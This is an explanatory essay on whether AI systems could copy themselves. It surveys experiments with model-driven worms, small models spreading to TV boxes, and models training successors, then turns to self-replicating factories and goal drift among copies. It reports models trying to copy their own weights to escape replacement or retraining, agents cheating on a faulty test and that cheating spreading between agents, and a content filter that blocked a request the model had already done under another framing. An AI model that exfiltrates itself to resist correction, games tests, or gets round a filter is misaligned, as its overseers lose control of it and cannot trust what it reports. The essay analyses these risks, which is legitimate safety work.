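The most important reason is that somebody had put a weakness in every machine on the test network. With a doubling time of 38 hours, each copy gained about 0.44 machines a day. If copies lasted ten days, the median time companies take to detect an intrusion according to a report that Air and colleagues cite, the reproduction number would be 4.4. If only one machine in 20 were open to attack and the rate of spread fell in proportion, the reproduction number would be 0.22, and the outbreak would soon die out.

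The worm probably doubled faster than the average of once every 38 hours early in the week and more slowly later, because it had used up most of its feedstock by the end. It might have grown faster on a larger network with the same weaknesses.

The figure of 20.4 infected machines overstates the number of independent copies, because the worm put the full model only on machines with a suitable GPU. On the others it installed just the harness, which sent its queries to an infected machine that had the model. This let the worm spread to devices far too small to run a model, but the harness on those devices would stop working if defenders cleaned the machines it depended on.

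A real worm might also do better. Guan and colleagues deliberately left out features that would have helped theirs to hide. Their worm also exploited three flaws that became public only after its model's training had ended, by reading published warnings about them. Anthropic co-founder Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 467* that the worm succeeded about 80 percent of the time in detecting a weakness, 53 percent in exploiting it and 88 percent in copying itself afterwards, or about 37 percent for the whole sequence. If one copy failed against a machine, another could try a different plan. At 37 percent an attempt, at least one of three independent attempts would succeed about three quarters of the time.

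### The size of a copy

Ordinary computer worms are small, but the weights of Qwen3.5-122B take up about 119 gigabytes. Transferring them takes 16 minutes over a fast connection of one gigabit a second, and about 13 hours over a home connection that uploads at 20 megabits a second.

The strongest models are much larger. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*, writes that some are thought to have more than 5 trillion parameters, the individual numbers that make up the weights. At about one byte each, as in the Qwen file, 5 trillion parameters take up about 5,000 gigabytes. Holding them in memory would take more than 60 of the 80-gigabyte data-centre GPUs that Air and colleagues used. A model of this size could not copy itself from one hacked server to another. It would need a large part of a data centre that someone was paying for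 and expecting to use.

Outside experts made similar points about the Palisade test in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*. They expected that moving hundreds of gigabytes around a monitored company network would attract attention. Air and colleagues reply that organisations that work with AI regularly transfer large models, and that their agents used several transfer methods, which makes a general alarm harder to design. Both could be right, since a transfer that would look strange at an accounting firm might look routine at an AI company, which also has the GPUs a copied model would need.

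Air and colleagues acknowledge that only a small share of servers on the internet have suitable GPUs. They estimate that a copy takes 30 to 60 minutes and warn that this is faster than people can respond. But if a copy needs a month to find and break into another such server, and defenders remove it after ten days, its reproduction number is only a third. An outbreak that began with one copy would involve 1.5 machines in total, on average. As with Barlow's probes, copying quickly helps little if most of the time is spent reaching the next supply of resources.

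### Running on television boxes

The shortage of GPUs would matter less if a model could run on cheap devices, which are far more numerous and often badly protected. In a study for Anthropic, *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (12 October 2026), Zhou and Freeman estimate that small models may be only months away from being able to copy themselves across devices such as smart ovens and television boxes. They expect a population of these copies to double in days and to be hard to shut down because it would have no central point.

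The researchers tested the parts of this scenario in separate experiments. In one, a model with 9 billion parameters got a language model running on eight of nine kinds of hardware. In another, the researchers split a 26-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 4 across 15 Android television boxes. Each box cost about $55 and had 4 gigabytes of memory, too little to hold the model alone. Together, the boxes ran the model at 0.39 tokens a second (a token is a piece of text, usually a little shorter than a word). At that speed, an agent that needed 100,000 tokens to plan and carry out its next copy would take about three days.

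The experiment closest to full replication used eight cloud machines that imitated Android devices. GLM-5.2, a larger open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, had to find the machines, copy files to them and start a working model on each. It reached all eight in four of five trials. A Chinese news article, 华尔街见闻's *Claude团队又搞事* (2026), adds that it reached seven in the remaining trial, and that it installed a different model, with 8 billion parameters. No smaller open-weight model completed every step. Zhou and Freeman project that small models will match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their past rate.

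Gregory Kurtzer, who founded the Rocky Linux operating system, objected that the experiment "was engineered to succeed". According to Nolan, his reasons were that the researchers' own software launched the AI programs, the prompt told them to spread, and the target machines required no password. *The Register* and the AI researcher Ravid Shwartz-Ziv raised similar objections. The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026) notes that Zhou and Freeman had already called their result an upper bound on real-world success because of the missing login. It also notes that GLM-5.2 ran on a separate server because the imitation devices were too small for it.

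Kurtzer is right that this was not a self-replicating AI. The model that did the planning stayed where it was, and the models it installed were too weak to continue without it. His objection about the missing password is weaker, because other researchers had already shown that AI agents can break into weakly defended machines. It was less clear whether a model could get another model running on unfamiliar hardware, and the experiments provided evidence about that. But nobody has yet shown one small model doing everything on cheap devices, including breaking in, installing itself and starting the next copy.

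In a less publicised but possibly more important result, small models left notes for later copies, and their success rate in setting up a model rose from 45 percent in the first generation to as much as 84 percent in later ones. If everything else stayed the same, that would nearly double the reproduction number. A population could therefore get better at spreading without any change to its weights.

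Even a very successful outbreak of this kind would collect little computing power. Zhou and Freeman considered a network of two million infected devices, about the peak size of the Kimwolf botnet, which used ordinary malware. In groups of 15, those devices could run about 133,000 copies of the model. 华尔街见闻 reports their estimate that the whole network would equal about 40 H100s, a common data-centre GPU. At the rental prices that Air and colleagues quote, 40 H100s cost between $100 and $160 an hour. An AI that only wanted more computing power would do better to earn money and rent it. Infected television boxes would mainly attract an AI or a criminal who needed copies that nobody could switch off.

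### Training a new model instead of copying one

A model that couldn't access its own weights might try to train a successor. Hintze tested this in November 2026 with very small models. The first had about 1.2 million parameters, roughly 1/100,000 as many as Qwen3.5-122B. When prompted, it wrote a 1,791-character program. Running the program created a new model and trained it to write the same program, so the text served both as instructions to run and as data to copy, like von Neumann's tape.

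The program, which Claude Opus 5.5 had written, worked for all three generations that Hintze followed. Of 20 offspring in each generation, 14 or 15 were exact copies, and the rest had errors that stopped them from reproducing. Hintze then asked other models to write their own program. Five of nine leading models produced one that worked and whose offspring also reproduced, as did two of seven open-weight models with 14 to 32 billion parameters. All 18 models that Hintze ran locally, the largest with 30 billion parameters, failed. Opus 5.5 was among the nine leading models, but its maker's content filter blocked the direct request, even though the model had written every program in the study as a coding assistant.

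These tiny models could do nothing except reproduce. A large model would also have to pass on its knowledge, which Hintze concludes is technically and economically infeasible for now. Training an offspring on samples from one of the smallest ready-made language models, with 0.6 billion parameters, took billions of tokens and days of GPU time, and the offspring acquired only part of its parent's knowledge. Copying the weights file is still by far the most efficient way for an AI to make a capable copy of itself.

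### Copying without being asked

In the separate tests by Air, Guan, Zhou and their colleagues, the agents spread because somebody told them to. That creates one kind of danger, since criminals could give the same instruction. The agents' refusals offer little protection. Qwen3.5-122B refused 77 of the 124 requests in its first set of runs and none of the 114 in the next, and anyone with a model's weights can retrain it not to refuse.

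In some of Air and colleagues' successful runs, the agent downloaded the Qwen weights from a public website instead of transferring them from the first machine, though nobody had suggested it. That showed some initiative, but the agent was only choosing how to do a task that someone else had set. To find out whether an AI would copy itself without being told to, researchers have to give it a different task and see whether it copies itself anyway.

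In experiments in 2025, Zhang and colleagues gave agents access to a Kubernetes cluster, a group of computers with software that can start more copies of a program when there is more work to do. According to Air and colleagues' summary, more than half of the models tried to replicate under operational pressure. This result is less alarming than it looks, because starting extra copies is the normal way to handle a heavy load on such a system, and a human engineer might have done the same. An agent that copies itself to meet a workload also has a reason to stop when it has enough copies. It would be more worrying if the agent started far more copies than the work required, or kept them running after the work was done.

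Threats to a model's future have produced clearer cases. Meinke and colleagues found in 2024 that leading models sometimes tried to copy their weights to another server when they learned that a new model would replace them. That year, Greenblatt and colleagues trained Claude 3 Opus on documents indicating that its maker would retrain it to comply with harmful requests. It then tried to copy its weights out in 35 to 80 percent of trials, compared with 0.5 percent in a control condition. This roughly fits Omohundro's argument, since a model that expects to lose its goals can protect them by getting a copy out. But the researchers designed these situations to elicit the behaviour, and the low rate in the control condition suggests that the model did not simply tend to copy itself regardless of the situation.

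The UK's AI Security Institute reported in December 2025 that it had seen no spontaneous attempts at self-replication in its tests, although the success rate of leading models on its replication tasks had risen from 5 to 60 percent over the previous two years. Air and colleagues expect spontaneous attempts to appear as companies train agents to pursue longer tasks, because a shutdown would interrupt more of an agent's work and extra machines would be more useful to it. This prediction is reasonable, but it still rests mainly on Omohundro's reasoning and not on anything that agents have done outside such tests.

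## Could AI run factories that build more factories?

A program that spreads by taking over computers stops growing when it runs out of computers. To keep growing, it would need new chips and the power to run them. Chip plants depend on pure silicon, chemicals and very precise machines from other factories, which in turn depend on mines, roads and power lines. People do much of the work at every stage. An AI could outgrow the existing stock of computers without human help only if it controlled robots that could do all this work, including building more robots.

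Nobody has built such a system. In 1980, engineers worked out in some detail what one would have to contain, and economists have since estimated how fast one could grow.

### A factory on the Moon

NASA became interested in self-replicating machines because they could make huge projects affordable. A 1979 planning group considered how to make a million tonnes of solar cells on the Moon, starting with a single 100-tonne load of equipment. According to Freitas and Merkle, ordinary machinery would have needed 6,000 years, while machinery that first made more of itself would have needed less than 20.

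The following summer, four members of a NASA study in California designed a factory to do this. Their design appears in NASA's *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (1982). The factory starts as a 100-tonne "seed". In the version that Freitas and Zachary (1981) describe, some robots melt the lunar soil with focused sunlight to make a floor of basalt slabs, and others strip-mine the soil around it. One part of the factory extracts chemical elements, another turns them into parts and electronics, and a third assembles the parts into machines. The factory grows outwards as a disc.

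The seed needs one working year to produce its own mass, and the NASA team allowed two calendar years for each working year. On that schedule, one seed would become 512 factories after 20 years and 524,288 after 40, enough to make 52 million tonnes of goods a year. Unchecked doubling would produce about three billion seeds, enough to cover the Moon, in about 65 years, though crowding would slow growth well before then.

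The team divided closure into three kinds. A factory has matter closure if it can make all its own parts, energy closure if it can power itself, and information closure if it can control all the work. People on Earth could supply missing information by radio, but missing parts would have to arrive by rocket. AI would help mainly with information closure. Remote-controlled arms have handled radioactive material since the 1940s, so machines could do skilled physical work long before they could direct themselves.

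Matter closure is hard because every machine needs other machines to make it. Suppose a factory contains N kinds of part, and making each kind requires, on average, m further kinds that are not yet on the list. Those require more in turn, and the full list comes to

N / (1 − m)

With 1,000 kinds of part and m = 0.5, the list ends at 2,000. With m = 0.9 it ends at 10,000, and if m is 1 or more, it never ends. The team argued that the list must be finite, because human industry already makes all the machines it uses. But they did not know how small a self-sufficient "machine economy" could be.

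The team also calculated how much lunar soil a factory would have to process for each kilogram of its own mass. Getting more than 90 percent of the material takes only 2 to 14 kilograms of soil. Getting all of it takes 45 kilograms for the team's own design, which uses 18 chemical elements, and 2,984 kilograms for a machine with the mix of 84 elements that American industry consumed in the 1970s. A 100-tonne copy would therefore need 4,500 tonnes of soil with the team's design and about 300,000 tonnes with the 84-element mix. The scarcest element determines how much soil is needed, so a designer can greatly reduce the amount by doing without that element.

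Complete closure was therefore possible in principle, but the team thought it might be cheaper to import the last 5 to 10 percent. Earlier studies of space factories that did not copy themselves had estimated that 90 to 96 percent of the mass could be made on site. The rest would be "vitamin parts" such as microelectronics, ball bearings and precision instruments.

### Why the last few percent matter

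Suppose a 100-tonne factory and its descendants each build one copy a year, and 5 percent of each copy's mass must be imported. The first copy needs 5 tonnes of imports. The next year there are two factories to copy, which takes 10 tonnes, and the year after that it takes 20. Imports would reach 640 tonnes in the eighth year and 2.6 million tonnes in the twentieth.

If the supplier can deliver only 1,000 tonnes a year, doubling ends after the eighth year. After that, the supplier can support at most 200 new factories a year, however many already exist. The table gives the same calculation for other levels of closure.

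| Share of mass made on site | Imports per new factory | Full years of doubling | New factories per year after that |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10 tonnes | 7 | 100 |
| 95% | 5 tonnes | 8 | 200 |
| 99% | 1 tonne | 10 | 1,000 |
| 99.9% | 0.1 tonnes | 14 | 10,000 |
| 100% | none | imports set no limit | imports set no limit |

Going from 90 to 99.9 percent cuts the imports per factory a hundredfold, but it adds only seven years of doubling.

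A more recent design is much smaller and further from closure. Borgue and Hein (2020), in *Near-Term Self-replicating Probes*, asked what a probe weighing less than 100 kilograms could copy with technology that existed or was close. Their probe scoops up metal powder from an asteroid, mixes it with a binder to make metal clay, and prints parts from it. A robotic arm then assembles them. The probe can make 47 of its 70 kilograms, or roughly 70 percent, from asteroid material. The other 23 kilograms are computers, sensors, radios, solar cells and other parts. The first probe must carry a set of these from Earth for every copy it will make, so copying stops when the sets run out.

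Each copy saves little launch mass, because a conventional probe needs no mining or printing equipment and would weigh only 25 kilograms. Borgue and Hein estimated that the self-copying version becomes cheaper to launch only after about 17 copies. They kept the self-copying probe small partly because the AI of the time could not manage a large factory. Better AI would ease that restriction, but the probe would still need a way to make chips. Machines that print electronics or solar cells weighed more than 100 kilograms, more than the probe itself, and would have been even harder to copy.

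The percentage of its own mass that a factory can make is a poor measure of its independence for the same reason. A robot's chips may be a tiny share of its weight, but it can't work without them. A factory that makes 99.9 percent of its own mass could still depend entirely on a chip plant elsewhere.

One answer is to start with low closure and raise it gradually. *Bootstrapping Space Industry* (Metzger et al., 2012) proposed landing 12 tonnes of equipment on the Moon over about 20 years. People would operate it remotely at first. Each generation of machines would make a larger share of the next, until the industry needed nothing from Earth. By then it would have grown to at least 156 tonnes, with 60 humanoid robots. The plan makes the early stages much easier but only postpones the problem of making chips.

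### Automating the industry that already exists

The world's industry already makes all its own parts, but it still needs people to do so. An AI on Earth would therefore not have to fit a whole economy into 100 tonnes; it would have to run existing industry without people. The NASA team wrote in 1980 that if automation continued, a whole national industry would become, "for all practical purposes", a self-replicating system, even if nobody designed one.

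In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026) estimated how fast such an industry could grow. He assumed AI that can do all the mental work people do, and robots it can use for the physical work, but no other new technology. He used US government tables from 2017 of what each of 402 industries buys from the others, along with records of the equipment each industry owns. He added the cost of replacing workers with robots and computing. Then he looked for the mix of industries that could grow fastest using only one another's products. The method comes from von Neumann, who worked on growing economies as well as self-copying machines.

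For an economy with a single product, the calculation is short. If each dollar's worth of equipment produces g dollars' worth of new equipment a year, after paying for materials, energy and wear, and all of it goes into growth, the doubling time in years is

T = ln 2 / g

Binder's 2026 essay *The AI industrial explosion part 1* gives a central value of 0.788 per year for the growth rate g if factories run at the pace of a national emergency, which is a doubling time of about ten and a half months. If half the output went to people rather than to building more factories, the doubling time would be about 20 months. The result is close to other estimates that assume full automation, including one Davidson and Hadshar published in 2025.

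A lack of workers for extra factories keeps industry from growing this fast today. Americans consume about four fifths of what they produce, and most of the rest replaces worn-out equipment. If factories could also make their workers, reinvesting far more would be profitable. Robots would add little to the cost. A $30,000 robot that worked around the clock in place of people earning $30 an hour would pay for itself in about six weeks. Even if robots and computing cost ten times as much as Binder assumed, and factories ran no harder than they do now, the economy would double in just over two years.

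He also tested several physical limits:

- Mining would need two to three times as much equipment for metals such as copper and nickel as companies used up the best ores. This would slow growth only slightly, because mining is about 1 percent of output.
- Oil would run short by the time the economy had grown about fourfold. Without fossil fuels, doubling would take closer to two years than one.
- New factories take time to build. Tesla's plant in Shanghai took 168 days, but most take one to two years. With these delays included, the economy still doubles in well under two years.

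His later essay *The AI industrial explosion part 3* allows for production methods better suited to rapid growth and reaches a central estimate of four to eight months.

These speeds assume an industry already organised to copy itself, which today's industry is not. Binder expects the first doubling of total output to take several years. Electricity generation would need about four years to double and another two to double again, because it is already large and requires a lot of equipment.

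An AI that set out to build factories would have few robots to start with. The idea of using robots to build robots is decades old. Freitas and Zachary report that Japan's FANUC planned to open a plant in 1980 where robots would make other robots, with 100 people supervising. But a plant like that still buys motors, metal and chips from ordinary suppliers. In August 2026, Binder wrote that the economy had few autonomous robots and too few of the machine tools needed to build more. The best systems could fold laundry and assemble cardboard boxes. China's Unitree was selling a child-sized humanoid robot for about $13,500, so the price of a robot's body may soon matter less than what the robot can do.

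### The slowest task

Economists who expect much slower growth mostly doubt that machines will take over every task. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, treat production as a chain of tasks that are all essential, so that plenty of one can't make up for too little of another. In a simple version with two tasks, output is

Y = 1 / (1/Y₁ + 1/Y₂)

where Y₁ and Y₂ are the amounts of each task done. If both are 1, output is 0.5. If machines raise the first to 1,000 and people keep doing the second at 1, output rises only to 0.999. A thousandfold improvement in half of the work has merely doubled production.

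When they simulated a future in which AI continues the past pattern of automation, US growth reached only 2.5 percent a year by 2075. They estimated which tasks machines had taken over in the past by asking ChatGPT's Deep Research tool, a step they call "heroic". In a second simulation, the whole economy automated as fast as the computer industry has, and growth exploded around 2060, once machines took over the last human tasks.

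Binder replies that people whose jobs disappear can move to the tasks that remain. If people had to do only one task in 20, production could grow 20-fold before it ran short of workers, and by then AI would probably have learned the remaining tasks. But 20-fold growth is only a little over four doublings, and retraining factory workers as chip engineers would take time. The larger disagreement is about whether full automation will happen. Trammell and Korinek find that fully automating production would sharply raise growth even without automating research. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) reviews the arguments and concludes that explosive growth is plausible but that high confidence in it is unwarranted, partly because of possible physical bottlenecks.

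Chips are the most likely bottleneck. Readers of Binder's first essay argued that production of the most advanced chips might be very hard to double every year, because it is complex and new capacity takes a long time to build. One expected chips, rather than money or energy, to limit AI soon. Binder answered that chip production is a small part of the equipment an automated economy would need, so the economy could expand it early. He admitted that he had not studied the question in detail and might have missed a bottleneck within a larger industry.

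His answer is too hasty, because a component's share of total cost does not show how fast its makers can expand, and Jones and Tonetti's formula shows how much damage one slow task can do. Another reader suggested a better reply, that producers could make far more chips of older types even if the machines that print the finest patterns remained scarce. Whether that would be enough depends on how much computing a capable robot needs. Binder's central assumption is that it needs about as much as a human brain, but the estimate he relies on has a plausible range of four orders of magnitude.

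Another objection, that growth should stop when people have everything they want, does not apply to factories whose main product is more factories. It is a good reason to expect people to slow down an economy that they control and that serves consumers, since nobody will buy a new car every other day. But Binder's fastest-growing economy makes mostly machinery, metals and energy, and its owners might keep expanding it to stay ahead of rivals. An AI with an open-ended goal would not need customers either.

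### Heat from industry

The NASA team warned that a self-replicating system let loose on Earth could compete with people for space and energy and "smother us in its waste products". Nearly all the energy that factories use eventually becomes waste heat, so the limit that Freitas calculated for grey goo applies to them too.

People now use about 2 × 10¹³ watts, or 20 terawatts, according to Energy Central's *AI, Fusion and the Limits of Growth*. The Earth absorbs about 1.2 × 10¹⁷ watts of sunlight. If industry adds H watts of heat to the S watts the Earth absorbs, its average temperature rises from T to about

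T × (1 + H/S)^(1/4)

Starting from the present average of 288 K (15°C), this gives the following figures.

| Doublings of energy use | Heat (watts) | Share of absorbed sunlight | Warming |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 × 10¹³ | 0.02% | 0.01°C |
| 6 | 1.3 × 10¹⁵ | 1% | 0.8°C |
| 8 | 5.1 × 10¹⁵ | 4% | 3°C |
| 10 | 2.0 × 10¹⁶ | 17% | 12°C |
| 12 | 8.2 × 10¹⁶ | 68% | 40°C |

The table leaves out greenhouse gases and effects such as melting ice, which would add to the warming. Six doublings would warm the planet noticeably, and four more would be catastrophic. At the past growth rate that Energy Central assumes, tenfold a century, six doublings take about 180 years. If energy use followed Binder's schedule for electricity, doubling first in four years and then in two, and doubled every year after that, six doublings would take ten years.

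Greater efficiency would not delay this for long. In *The AI industrial explosion part 4*, Binder compares the energy that industry uses to make common materials with the minimum that chemistry requires, and finds that large-scale processes are already fairly close to it. Even halving the energy needed for everything would allow only one more doubling.

Solar power would help more, because panels on the ground mostly use sunlight that the Earth would have absorbed anyway, but they would need a lot of land. At 20 percent efficiency and average sunshine of 180 watts per square metre, supplying the energy for six doublings would take about 36 million square kilometres of panels. That is nearly a quarter of the world's land, and two more doublings would take almost all of it.

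An industry that kept doubling would therefore have a strong reason to move into space. The Sun gives off about 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts, and less than a billionth of that reaches the Earth. Energy use could double about 44 times before it matched the Sun's whole output, but only 12 or 13 times before it matched the sunlight the Earth absorbs. Factories in space would not heat the Earth unless they sent their energy back to it.

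People would have a reason to move industry off the planet once the warming began to harm them. An AI that did not care about people might wait longer, since many machines tolerate heat that would kill crops, but it would eventually have the same reason because its chips need cooling too. Leaving the Earth would bring back the problem of closure, because factories in space would depend on shipments from Earth until they could make their own chips.

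## Would copies keep the goals of the original?

An AI that moved its industry into space would have to leave much of the work to copies of itself, because radio signals take hours to reach the outer planets and years to reach other stars. The copies would be useful to it only if they kept pursuing its goal. If the goal is in the extra device D of von Neumann's design, an error in the description of D could produce a machine that still copies itself well but pursues a different goal.

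Competition could then make the change spread. Suppose a population of replicators doubles every ten days, and one in a million has a fault that makes it double every five, perhaps because it skips the work its builders wanted and only copies itself. The ratio of faulty copies to sound ones doubles every ten days, so the faulty ones are in the majority after 200 days, and their share keeps growing.

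A small advantage takes much longer to matter. If the faulty copies double every nine days instead of every five, they need nearly five years to catch up. By then the sound copies would have doubled 179 times, more than the 126 doublings needed to turn all the galaxy's stars into one-tonne probes. Slight differences therefore have little effect during a single burst of growth, but more once the feedstock has run out and the copies keep replacing one another, because that competition has no fixed end.

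### How much copying a description can survive

The chemist Manfred Eigen worked out in 1971 how long a description can be before copying errors destroy it. Suppose a description has L symbols and a copier gets each symbol right with probability q. A whole copy is then free of errors with probability q^L. If the correct version multiplies s times as fast as the faulty ones, it survives only if

s × q^L > 1

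When errors are rare, this is very nearly the same as

L < ln(s) / (1 − q)

The error threshold is the maximum length a replicator's description can have before copying errors appear faster than selection can remove them. Above that length, the correct version dies out even though it is the best at reproducing.

If the correct version multiplies twice as fast as the others and the copier makes one error per thousand symbols, the limit is 693 symbols. DNA is copied much more accurately. The philosophers Boudry and Friederich report in *The Selfish Machine?* that the basic copying process gets about one letter in 100,000 wrong, which would allow 69,000 letters. Proofreading and repair reduce the errors to at most about one in ten billion, which allows roughly seven billion.

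Computers can copy much more accurately. The weights of Qwen3.5-122B, the 119-gigabyte model from the Palisade tests, come to about 950 billion bits. A copier that got one bit in a billion wrong would make about 950 errors in every copy, so it would almost never make a perfect one. But the computer can divide the file into blocks of a million bits and compute a checksum for each, a short number that almost certainly changes if the block does. About one block in a thousand would fail the check, and the computer would copy that block again. A perfect copy then requires only about 0.1 percent more copying.

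Redundancy protects the file in storage. If a machine keeps three copies, each with one bit in a billion wrong at random, it can restore the file by taking the majority value for every bit. A restored bit is wrong only if at least two copies have that bit wrong, which happens about three times in 10¹⁸ bits. At that rate, only one in 350,000 restored Qwen files would contain an error.

Wiley used this kind of reasoning against Sagan and Newman's fear that a probe could turn cancerous. Visiting every star in the galaxy takes about 100 billion replications. A human body goes through about 100,000 times as many cell divisions in a lifetime, yet many people never get cancer. The comparison is a little too favourable to probes, because an immune system can kill a faulty cell, while a faulty probe may be light years from anything that could stop it. The checking equipment can also fail, so a careful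 designer would include several independent checks.

### Worn tools and dangerous journeys

Even if a probe's design were copied perfectly, the machines that build from it could get worse with each generation. Kowald (2015), in *Why Is There No Von Neumann Probe On Ceres?*, argued that this would stop probes from crossing the galaxy. He compared probes to ribosomes, which build the proteins for new ribosomes. If ribosomes are too inaccurate, each generation works less well than the last until production collapses. Above a critical accuracy, which living cells normally exceed, the error rate settles at a stable level. A probe's tools also make the next probe's tools, so their faults could accumulate "without a single bit being changed" in its computers.

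In Kowald's example, each generation works 95 percent as well as the one before. After n generations, the quality S and the years T needed to build a copy are

S(n) = 0.95ⁿ

T(n) = 425 / (S(n) − 0.1)

The first copy takes 500 years to build. Each later copy takes longer, and building becomes impossible once quality falls to 10 percent. If stars are five light years apart and the probes travel at 1 percent of light speed, they cover the first 100 light years in 29,000 years, take another 114,000 years to cover the next 100, and never get beyond 225 light years.

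The probes in this model are bound to fail because every generation loses quality and none can restore it. For centuries, toolmakers have used crude machines to make more precise ones by measuring the results and correcting them. Kowald accepts that engineers could avoid the collapse but thinks they would have no reason to, because high precision slows replication and builders who live for a few thousand years at most would prefer quick results from nearby stars. This explains the missing probes only if every civilisation is impatient. It is even less convincing if an AI builds the probes, because the AI may not have a limited lifespan.

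In *Fermi and Lotka*, the philosopher Peacock (2018) argued that probes would face a series of threats, and that the number of survivors would fall as an inverse power of the number of threats. He borrowed this pattern from Alfred Lotka, who found in 1926 that the number of scientists with n publications falls roughly as 1/n².

Even if the pattern holds for probes, it would not stop them from multiplying. Suppose the population doubles each generation, each generation faces one new threat, and the share of lineages that survive n threats is 1/n². After 20 generations, one probe would have about 2²⁰/20², or 2,600, surviving descendants, and the number would still be rising. Threats stop the spread only if each probe leaves, on average, fewer than one copy that survives to reproduce. If nine probes in ten are lost but each survivor launches 12 copies, the population still grows.

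### Probes that eat probes

To a mutant probe, another probe would be a convenient source of finished parts. Forgan (2019), in *Predator-Prey Behaviour in Self-Replicating Interstellar Probes*, used a network of 500 stars to simulate the predators that Chyba and Hand had imagined. At each star, the numbers of ordinary probes, R, and predators, P, change according to

dR/dt = bR(1 − R/K) − dRP

dP/dt = aRP − mP

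with further terms for probes that arrive from neighbouring stars or leave for them. Ordinary probes multiply at rate b until they approach K, the most the star can support, and predators catch them at a rate set by d. The predators multiply by eating them, at a rate set by a, and die at rate m.

In one of Forgan's main runs, each star can support 20,000 ordinary probes. With his figures and no travel between stars, the populations balance at about 1,000 ordinary probes and 430 predators per star. Predation keeps the number of ordinary probes 95 percent below what the star could support, but more than a thousand machines remain. Forgan concluded that predators can't explain why we see no probes.

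His ordinary probes survive because predators starve when prey is scarce. Chen, Ni and Ong (2022), in *Lotka-Volterra Models for Extraterrestrial Self-Replicating Probes*, objected that the predators, being mutated probes, could probably still mine asteroids as their ancestors did. When they added this to the equations, the predators kept multiplying however few ordinary probes were left. The ordinary probes died out, and the predators spread through the galaxy about as fast as the ordinary probes would have. The builders would therefore lose their fleet, although an observer at another star would see just as many probes.

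The model leaves out geography, which would help the originals for a while. Wiley had pointed out that predators would struggle to catch probes at an expanding front, because both travel at top speed and have to stop to reproduce. The originals could therefore keep spreading while mutants took over the stars behind them, at least until the front reached the edge of the galaxy.

Chen and colleagues also warn against a safeguard that stops a probe from foraging when it no longer recognises its own kind. Linking foraging to recognition might make a single mutation more likely to produce a predator that eats only the original probes. Such predators would keep the total number of probes down, but they would starve without the originals, so the originals could survive. Someone who wanted the fleet to keep its purpose might therefore prefer this safeguard despite the warning.

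### How exact copies come to differ

A random copying error is an unlikely source of new goals in an AI, because a computer can check every bit of the weights. But copies can still come to differ in several ways:

- **Further training.** A copy that keeps learning from its own work no longer has the same weights as the original.
- **Redesign.** A copy may build a more capable successor with entirely new weights.
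- **Circumstances.** Copies with identical weights may have different instructions, memories and tasks, and so act differently.
- **Influence.** Copies read one another's messages and work, and may pick up habits from them.

Checksums don't protect against these changes, because they can show that two files are identical but not that two different models have the same goal. An AI trying to preserve its goal could refuse to change its weights, but it would then give up any improvement that required changing them. To improve safely, it would have to solve for its successors the problem that people now face with AI, of making sure that a new system has the goals its makers intended.

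Copies can conflict even when their goals are described in the same words. If each of two copies wants to keep itself running, they have a conflict over the last computer, whereas if both want to make paperclips, either can let the other have it.

### Would selection make AI systems selfish?

Natural selection needs variation, inheritance and differences in how fast the variants spread. Hendrycks (2023) argued in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* that AI development meets all three conditions. Companies build many different systems, base new ones on old ones, and use the successful ones more widely. Traits can also be inherited without exact copying, as when developers reuse training data or imitate one another's designs.

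Hendrycks expects the result to be selfish AI. By "selfish" he means behaviour that helps a system spread at others' expense, whether or not the system intends it. His example is a company that tells its AI not to get caught breaking the law, while a more careful rival tells its AI not to break it. The less constrained AI has more options, so it will sometimes do better. If customers switched to it and competitors copied it, such systems would become more common even if nobody wanted that outcome. If the two types started equally common and the less constrained one spread 10 percent faster in each generation, it would make up 99 percent of the total after 50 generations.

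In *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (Quillette, 2026), Boudry calls Darwinian selection a proven way to produce selfish creatures, whereas he thinks the instrumental convergence argument rests on contested assumptions. But he doubts that AI is undergoing this kind of selection.

In their paper, Boudry and Friederich compare AI development to the domestication of animals. Breeders can choose to breed docile dogs, and companies and customers can likewise choose AI systems that obey, however fiercely the companies compete. The paper adds that engineers often redesign systems in large steps and borrow ideas from unrelated ones, which leaves less room for the gradual, blind selection that shaped living things. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) goes further, arguing that people select AI for usefulness and so make it submissive, the opposite of selfish. On that view, the danger is an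 AI that flatters its users and confirms their unhealthy beliefs.

But flattery also shows the weakness of the domestication argument. People can select only for what they notice, and Hendrycks points out that an AI can spread by merely appearing useful. A breeder can see whether a dog bites, but a customer may never find out how an AI got its results. The argument is therefore stronger for faults that quickly become obvious than for deception.

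It also applies only while people do the selecting. Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that AIs which "go feral", reproducing without human supervision, could be a grave danger. The AI worms in recent experiments suggest what selection might then look like. Defenders would remove the copies they could find, leaving those that hid or spread best. Fixed weights would limit how far the copies could evolve, but in Zhou and Freeman's experiments small models left notes for later copies, which is already a simple form of inheritance.

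### Cheating that spreads between identical agents

Habits can also spread among copies without reproduction. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on this with 20,111 AI agents, counting an agent again in each round. Each agent had to write a program that would pass a set of tests, but one test was faulty and every correct program failed it. The rules told agents not to write code aimed at particular tests, and to report the problem if they could not finish the task honestly. An agent cheated if it made the faulty test pass anyway.

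Most of the agents ran on one OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna, whose weights never changed, but their behaviour depended heavily on what they had seen other agents do.

| What the agent had seen | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| Nothing (working alone) | 7% |
| Only honest work by teammates | 4% |
| A teammate's cheat, marked as accepted | 94% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had assessed and almost always rejected | 34% |

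In networks of 256 agents, Vaid planted a single cheat and let each agent see the work of six neighbours. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44 percent cheated, compared with 2 percent of the rest. The share of all agents that cheated rose from 11 percent in the first round after the planted cheat to 30 percent three rounds later. When honest agents posted warnings, that share reached only 12 percent.

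The agents may have taken an accepted cheat as permission, or they may have learned from it how to pass the test. Vaid's results suggest that both played a part. Copying fell from 96 to 68 percent when an added line said that an audit had reversed the acceptance, so approval mattered, but most agents still used the method.

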